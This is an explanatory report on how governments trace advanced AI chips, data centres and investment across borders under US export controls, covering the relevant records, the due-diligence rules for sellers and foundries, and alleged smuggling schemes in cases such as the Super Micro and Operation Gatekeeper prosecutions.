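# Tracing advanced chips, data centres and foreign investment across borders

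## What has to be traced, and why is it hard across borders?

Advanced AI chips are processors used to train and run large AI models, and they are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and its H100, H200 and B200 come up most often. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send such chips to China. Later rules extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. Tracing means finding out where the chips went after the sale, who owns them, who uses them and who paid for the data centre they are in, to check whether those rules are being followed.

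In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this tracing. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses. The EAR still apply to goods after they leave the country, so a sale between two companies in Malaysia can break American law. But in practice, BIS needs Malaysia's help to inspect either company's records.

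### From the designer to the remote customer

An H200 chip that ends up in a Malaysian data centre, for example, is designed by Nvidia, which has no chip factory of its own. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The bare processor is then packaged on a common base with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea. TSMC does much of this packaging in Taiwan, and specialist firms do the rest. Because these contractors all work to Nvidia's order, the finished chip belongs to Nvidia or one of its subsidiaries, though it may never have been in America.

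From here the route depends on the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as the American firms Super Micro and Dell or Taiwan's Gigabyte. These builders buy the chips and own them while assembling the servers, often outside their home country. Three large American distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, handle much of the wholesale trade. They rarely deal with the final customer and instead sell to many small resellers around the world. A reseller in Singapore can buy a server and own it for a week while the machine is flown from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur.

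The Malaysian operator then buys the server and switches it on. One company may own the building while another owns the machines and rents floor space. The final customer, in Shanghai for example, rents the computing power over a network without owning a chip or importing anything. Such rentals became a large business. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as a result.

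Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. The foreign reseller is also liable under the EAR, but proving a violation usually requires company records, and perhaps a visit, in a country where BIS has no authority of its own.

### Four questions and who can answer them

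| What a government may want to know | Where the answer lies | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Export filings and customs declarations; after delivery, the inventory of the site | Customs and export authorities of each country; the data-centre operator |
| Who owns it? | Contracts and invoices; company registers | Buyer and seller; the registrar where the owner is incorporated |
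| Who uses it? | Customer accounts and access logs | The operator or cloud provider |
| Who financed the site? | Loan agreements, shareholdings, investment-screening files | Lenders, investors and screening authorities |

For the H200 in the example, the answers could be Malaysia, a company registered in Singapore, a customer in Shanghai and a fund in an offshore centre. No single authority sees all four. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read American export filings, which are not public, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that filings and licences give a running total of past shipments and do not show what is installed today. The EAR does not require ordinary buyers to keep inventory logs. Ownership is also hard to trace because the shareholder listed in a register is often another company, and the person who ultimately controls it may not be listed anywhere.

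### The legal vocabulary

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a server can be transferred without being moved. A stopover doesn't change the legal destination, so goods that leave the United States for China by way of Singapore count as an export to China under the export definition reproduced in CustomsMobile's *15 CFR 734.13* (2016).

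The example chip went from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States, but the EAR still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. For advanced chips, the rule applies to every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

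Two lists identify many of the organisations and countries that US export controls restrict. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. Country Group D:5 names countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. There are 22 by the count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, while the chip rules name Macau separately.

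To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 16,000 TPP. To add up different chip models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. An H200 counts as one H100e by TPP; its advantage over the H100 is in memory.

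### Controls since 2022, and what Nvidia may sell to China now

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A year later it restricted sales to third countries when the chips were for a company headquartered in China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). By late 2026 the licence requirement applied to about 40 countries, and worldwide to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The Biden administration's last move, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have divided the world into tiers. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, citing harm to American innovation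 and to diplomacy with partner countries (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, 2026).

US policy towards China itself has gone back and forth. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to stay within US limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS wrote this into its rules in January 2026. In November 2026 BIS tightened controls again, on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and on shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

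The January rule still governs direct sales. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and weaker models qualify for this review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Every licence requires that an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, that sales to China and Macau not exceed half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States, and that the buyer screen its own remote users.

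Licensing depends on a chip's route as well as its model. Only exports from the United States get this treatment. BIS presumes denial for reexports, exports from other countries and transfers within China. An H200 for a Chinese buyer therefore travels from Taiwan to America, where the government collects a 25% tariff and the laboratory tests the chip, and then to China. BIS also presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China, so the company has a better chance of a licence for an H200 in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

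By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Far fewer seem to have been put into use. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. As of December 2026, Nvidia can legally sell the H200 and weaker chips to licensed Chinese buyers but is not shipping the H200.

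Reuters reported, in an article carried by Republic World, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. US rules counted those chips as having reached China, even though Chinese rules did not. The reported number is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would work out to $4,000 per chip for a product that sells for tens of thousands. Either Nvidia booked most of that stock in other quarters or the count is too high.

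### Singapore: the bill, the shipment and the data centre

In early 2025 Washington was looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Nvidia's accounts seemed to support this suspicion, because they attributed 22% of its revenue for the quarter ending October 2024 to Singapore, more than to any country except the United States. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws* (2025), Nvidia replied that its filings report "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations, and that many customers use Singaporean entities to buy products for the US and the West.

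Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that the 22% reflected where Nvidia's customers were billed, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue. Nvidia took in about $35 billion that quarter, so it billed customers in Singapore for about $7.7 billion but delivered less than $350 million worth of goods there.

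Both percentages are shares of revenue, not of chips. The minister said the delivered products mainly serve large enterprises and the Singapore government (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (November 2026) later reported that 1% of the chips are used in the country, which is a different claim from 1% of revenue coming from products delivered there.

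The ministry said only that the goods behind the other roughly 21 points did not enter Singapore. They may have gone to Texas or Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong conceded in November 2026 that the government has no information about some activities outside its borders. The gap between billing and delivery therefore doesn't show how much smuggling took place, or whether any did.

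During 2025, Nvidia began to report sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing address, according to The Straits Times' *Brief rally for S’pore tech stocks after Nvidia’s strong earnings exceed forecasts*. The same article puts the 2025 revenue of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion, almost half the worldwide total, but that figure is based on the seller's address. Depending on the measure and the year, Singapore accounts for under 1%, 22% or nearly half of Nvidia's business.

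### Why trace at all?

The American case for tracing chips rests on security. BIS wants to keep China from buying or making chips that would give it a military advantage, and Morrison Foerster describes the broader aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can put into frontier AI, including for civilian uses. A licence rule does little for either aim if chips can change hands without regulators knowing. Avellar and Grunewald add a reason that is not specific to China. They argue that states that one day agree to limit AI development would need ways to check on each other, and that export controls are a place to try these out.

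Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, thought the controls were a mistake. He said in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", and he argued that shutting out American chipmakers could help their Chinese rivals. The administration partly agreed. When BIS (2026) announced the H200 rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But once Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce dependence on American technology, which weakens the case that such sales could win the market back. Huang's defenders can fairly reply that three years of controls had taught Beijing to reduce that dependence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November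 rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute.

The harm to lawful trade is easier to see. Most buyers in Southeast Asia are not fronts, yet many now need a licence because of where they are. According to media reports in November 2026, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to the region altogether, though Singapore had not confirmed this. This harm is mainly an argument against controls on whole countries. Better tracing could reduce it, because a government that can tell one Singaporean buyer from another has less reason to suspect them all. But tracing also burdens lawful businesses, since sellers must question their customers and data-centre operators must open their records on clients who have done nothing wrong.

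## What records does a chip leave, and what must its sellers find out?

Governments start with paperwork when they try to tell honest buyers from front companies. An H200 server sold to a buyer in Malaysia can leave eight kinds of record by the time someone switches it on.

| Record | Who holds it | Who may see it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Chip designer, server builder, owner | Those companies; inspectors on a visit | Someone moves the sticker to another machine |
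| Purchase order | Buyer and seller | Both parties; investigators on request | A front company orders for somebody else |
| End-user statement | Seller; BIS if it reviews a licence | The same | The buyer invents a use or a site |
| US electronic export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder; US government | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs | The exporter misclassifies the goods or names a forwarder as the final recipient |
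| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier, forwarder, sender and receiver | Those parties and customs | The description is vague, or forwarders appear at both ends |
| Customs entry | Importer or its broker; local customs authority | That authority; foreign ones if it agrees | The importer gives a wrong code, value or origin |
| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse and owner of the goods | Those parties; auditors with access | Staff sign for sealed crates without opening them |
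| Data-centre inventory | Operator | The operator; governments where a law or licence requires it | The operator lists machines that have left |

Only the serial number identifies a particular machine. The other records mostly describe quantities of a product, so a diverted server can have the same paperwork as one that was not diverted.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could check the chain for a random sample of chips. The auditor compares the licence, purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing, looking for differences in the parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then uses tracking data, waybills and warehouse records to check that the goods moved as declared. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures.

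According to Morrison Foerster, American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that one network put a made-up brand on Nvidia hardware and declared it as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Another group allegedly wrote fake contracts for end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Someone who forges the contract, the end-user statement and the export filing will make sure they match, but it is harder to make the payments match too. ALX Solutions, a Californian exporter, allegedly listed freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients of its chips but received about $1 million from a company in China that was not listed as a recipient.

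The American records also have a large gap, because exporters submit electronic filings only for goods that leave the United States. A server flown from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur leaves no US filing, even though US law covers the shipment. To learn about it, BIS has to ask the seller or a foreign customs authority.

BIS filled part of this gap in November 2026. Sellers can ship advanced chips without a licence to American-owned companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil if they report the shipments monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The article does not list serial numbers, so BIS will know how many chips were shipped but will need the seller's records to match a chip seized in Shenzhen to a reported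 sale.

The same rule abolished BIS's "Data Center Validated End User" status, which required data centres that held it to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In Malaysia, by contrast, the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia designs, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What trade data can show

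Researchers outside government rarely see any of these documents. They work mostly from trade statistics, which customs authorities compile from import and export declarations.

Each declaration carries a product code. The first six digits follow the Harmonized System, a classification most countries share, and countries add digits of their own. Code 8471.50 covers computer processing units, including both AI servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and office servers worth a few thousand. Accelerator boards may go under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, together with much cheaper components. The export-control category for advanced AI chips, 3A090, belongs to a separate system and does not appear in ordinary trade statistics.

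Analysts therefore look at prices. Suppose a country imports 1,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each and 100 AI servers at $300,000 each. Its trade statistics show 1,100 machines worth $40 million, or about $36,000 each. An analyst can see that this average is too high for ordinary servers alone, but 1,100 mid-range machines could produce the same figure.

Another technique, often called mirror analysis, compares one country's exports with its partner's imports. If Taiwan reports $1 billion of server exports to Malaysia and Malaysia reports only $700 million of imports from Taiwan, the missing $300 million may have gone somewhere else, but the two customs services may also have used different codes, or some of the servers may have been in transit when the month ended. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, so a shortfall in imports is more suspicious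 than a small surplus. Sales through a third country also complicate the comparison. Malaysia may record a server that came through Singapore as an import from Taiwan, its country of origin, while Singapore records an export to Malaysia.

Diversion doesn't have to leave a gap between countries' trade figures. If a Malaysian importer correctly declares servers from Taiwan and later sends them to China falsely labelled as adapters, the Taiwanese and Malaysian figures still agree.

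Free-trade zones make servers harder to follow. Goods in a zone are physically in the country but outside its customs territory, so their owner can store, repack or resell them without a full import entry. Some countries leave these goods out of their import statistics until they enter the domestic market, so the exporting country reports a delivery that the host country has not counted. Customs officers also have little reason to question the product code, because most large trading countries charge no duty on servers or chips under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement.

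Records of individual shipments are much more useful. Commercial data firms sell them for some countries, with the names of the sender and receiver and sometimes the exact model. In October 2024, Bloomberg used such records to report that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent 1,111 high-end Dell AI servers to Russia in five months, which no six-digit code could have shown. But coverage is patchy. The United States releases records of cargo arriving by sea but keeps air cargo records confidential, and servers this expensive usually travel by air.

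### What a seller is supposed to know

Sellers have better information than analysts because they can question the customer before they ship. How much they must ask depends on how the EAR define "knowledge". A seller has knowledge of a diversion if it is aware that one is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller disregards facts or deliberately avoids them.

A seller who sees signs of possible diversion, known as red flags, must inquire before going ahead. Morrison Foerster's examples, drawn from BIS guidance and the 2025 prosecutions, include a customer with no history of using such equipment, a data centre without enough power or cooling for the chips it orders, and a payer with no apparent connection to the sale. A company's age can also matter. ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold. If the customer's answers don't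 resolve the red flag, BIS expects the seller to ask for an official opinion or apply for a licence.

BIS also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information to avoid knowing something. Its guidance gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to stop customers from discussing where a product will end up.

The standard has limits that favour sellers. BIS's guidance lets an exporter take a customer's statements at face value unless there is a red flag or a specific requirement to check them. A company can owe a civil penalty for its own unlicensed shipment even if it made an honest mistake. After a resale, the company is usually liable only if it had knowledge, because the reseller chooses the next buyer and the company isn't a party to that contract.

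Companies that supply foreign data centres could once rely on the absence of red flags, but in November 2026 BIS began requiring them to look for warning signs. To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has that knowledge unless the supplier first resolves the problem. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

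### Nvidia's view of its own customers

How much Nvidia can find out depends on the sales channel. In a direct sale, it has a contract with the customer. When Dell or Super Micro sells a server, that company has the contract, and Nvidia relies on what it passes on. A distributor knows which reseller bought a server but may not know who bought it next. If the next buyer was another reseller, the final customer's name may be only in the files of one small company abroad.

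Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip through such a chain. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. This is realistic, but it leaves out resellers, through whom diversion is easiest to hide.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Diversion can also start before a chip is made. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own and look for a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. Since 2020, US rules have barred the foundry TSMC from supplying Huawei, a Chinese technology company, without a licence. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, did not face that restriction when it ordered chips from TSMC.

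In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. A die is the unpackaged piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

The number of chips involved is uncertain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website gives a less definite figure, "potentially millions", for the chips Huawei ordered through a shell entity. If these chips were dies, 2 million would be enough for at most 1 million of Huawei's later 910C processors, which combine two dies each.

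The supply apparently lasted a long time. In October 2025, a year after the first discovery, TechInsights found that critical components of the 910C came from TSMC and from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the commerce secretary.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions. In its letter, the committee commended the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but it is unclear how much TSMC has paid, if anything.

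TSMC missed this even though it had the design and the silicon in its own factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons why a foundry may not know what it is making. Contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how a chip will perform. BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package them into a more powerful product.

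### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Under the rule, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and the foundry or packaging company needs a licence to export the chip unless the company can overcome that presumption. The rule applies to chips made with processes of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, including processors for phones and many other ordinary products. BIS chose criteria that companies can verify. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the finished product's transistor count with the packaging company.

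The rule gave companies three ways out:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorized designers have headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to provide information that the foundry reports to BIS.
- The foundry verifies for itself that the finished chip is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
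- One of 24 approved packaging companies verifies the transistor count.

For authorized designers, the foundry reports every quarter which chips it made and how many it sold. It also completes a know-your-customer form, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. BIS (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, applicants can keep authorized status for 180 days.

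For much of this time it was unclear whether the rule still applied. It worked together with a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had dropped. Alper reported for Reuters in August 2026 that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wanted the administration to make sure foundries did not supply untrusted Chinese firms. In his letter, Moolenaar (2026) asked BIS to make clear that the rule remained in effect and to say whether it had found any chips that were diverted because companies had not followed the rule. A committee chairman still had to ask 19 months after the rule took effect, which suggests that it was a weak safeguard in the meantime.

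BIS kept the rule in November 2026 but narrowed the ways to avoid it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) describes the change as oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, in another country on BIS's lists of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The designer itself must generally be approved or authorized. BIS also added a licence requirement for controlled chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, whatever the destination.

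*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme BIS wanted to prevent. Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into parts that each fell below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The article also reports concern in South Korea about lost business, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean and smaller designers had relied on the exemption.

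Some designers with no Chinese connection will also suffer, including Israeli ones, though nothing in the Sophgo case suggests that Israeli designers were the problem. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized because Israel is not in the eligible country groups. They face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

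### How far can sellers police the chain?

The argument for relying on sellers is mostly practical. Few foundries can make these chips, so BIS can learn about many designers by requiring reports from a handful of companies. Sellers also know the product, see the payment and can refuse the order. A critic quoted by Nellis (2026) said controls offer "no meaningful protection" if they can be circumvented through orders at the most advanced foundry.

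Sellers reply that they cannot tell where chips go after the first resale. This is largely true for Nvidia, but it is a poor excuse for a foundry, which deals with the designer directly. Even direct contact is not always enough, since in the Sophgo case TSMC knew its customer and still did not find out where the dies were going. The foundry rule is more promising where it relies on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which don't depend on the customer's honesty.

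A server seller has no comparable way to measure where a machine will go next. It can put audit rights, termination rights and a duty to cooperate with government checks in the contract, and require distributors to impose the same terms on resellers. These terms weaken with each sale, and a front company may have closed before anyone tries to enforce them. It seems reasonable to hold Nvidia responsible for checking its direct buyers and for acting on whatever it learns afterwards, but not for every later sale. A warranty claim from Shenzhen on a server that Nvidia's distributor sold to Kuala Lumpur, for example, would be a red flag in Nvidia's own files.

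## How have smugglers hidden where chips were going?

The most detailed public accounts of chip smuggling come from American court papers, most of which are accusations. A criminal complaint is an agent's sworn statement of facts that justify an arrest, and an indictment is a grand jury's formal charge, but the defendant may still win at trial. A guilty plea counts as a conviction, though only of the person who enters it.

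EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. The prosecutions have produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and in one of them a court excluded key evidence. The largest by value is the Super Micro case, whose defendants include one of the seller's founders.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the server builder Super Micro. Wally Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The grand jury charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government.

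According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped to Super Micro's site in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence to send the servers there.

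Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) and others mistakenly give this as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China, about a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks. The defendants may have been rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and would have required licences for most shipments to Southeast Asia.

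As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

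EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, and the real servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas over the whole scheme.

Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the servers. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for the visit. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

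Reports of a conviction in autumn 2026 refer to Sun, not Liaw. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the charges announced in March. Other reports date the plea to October, while EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

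Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His trial was to begin on 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes now gives his court date as 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's guilty plea does not prove the case against either man, though his testimony could be very important at Liaw's trial.

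The indictment leaves open who received the servers. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them. In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China.

### What Super Micro and Nvidia say

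Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company said in March that the alleged conduct violated its policies, Fox News reported. It put the two accused employees on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Liaw later left the board. Charles Liang, the chief executive, wrote that the company had been deceived. Its independent directors opened an investigation with an outside law firm and a consultancy.

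In August 2026, after that review, Super Micro said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager until the charges. Shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Super Micro had also broken export-control rules before, as Fortune pointed out.

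Nvidia is not a defendant either, and it has publicly responded to smuggling cases in much the same way each time. In early 2026 a spokesperson told The Wire China that Nvidia sells mainly to well-known partners who help it ensure that sales comply with US rules. The spokesperson added that the company does not support or repair restricted products, and that building data centres out of smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

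The lack of repairs does hurt a smuggler's customers. The rest of Nvidia's reply looks weaker after the Super Micro indictment. Super Micro is the kind of well-known partner Nvidia had in mind, and the buyers allegedly got finished servers, which are much easier to install than loose chips. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smuggling schemes are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need, but he thought smaller quantities could still be useful to research institutions or military users.

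### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia H100s and H200s to China. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had already pleaded guilty on 10 October, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025.

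Hsu ordered $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million, but prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu had founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite. The US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" in a news conference covered by KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

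The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In the first deal, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but The Wire China found from the court documents that the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu flew to North Carolina to inspect the goods and described them on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers". The baseboards went to Singapore on 25 November 2024 and then to Hong Kong.

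In the second deal, a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta on 24 February.

Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business in the city, organised workers there through a group chat. The workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five such shipments, which left for Canada as "adapters" and probably went on to China. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, the warehouse company's orders typically gave only the number, weight and size of the pallets.

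On 10 May 2025 someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent saw workers there changing the labels, and BIS then removed the chips. The smugglers thought the agent had stolen them. A contact of Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million to return them if a team could inspect them first.

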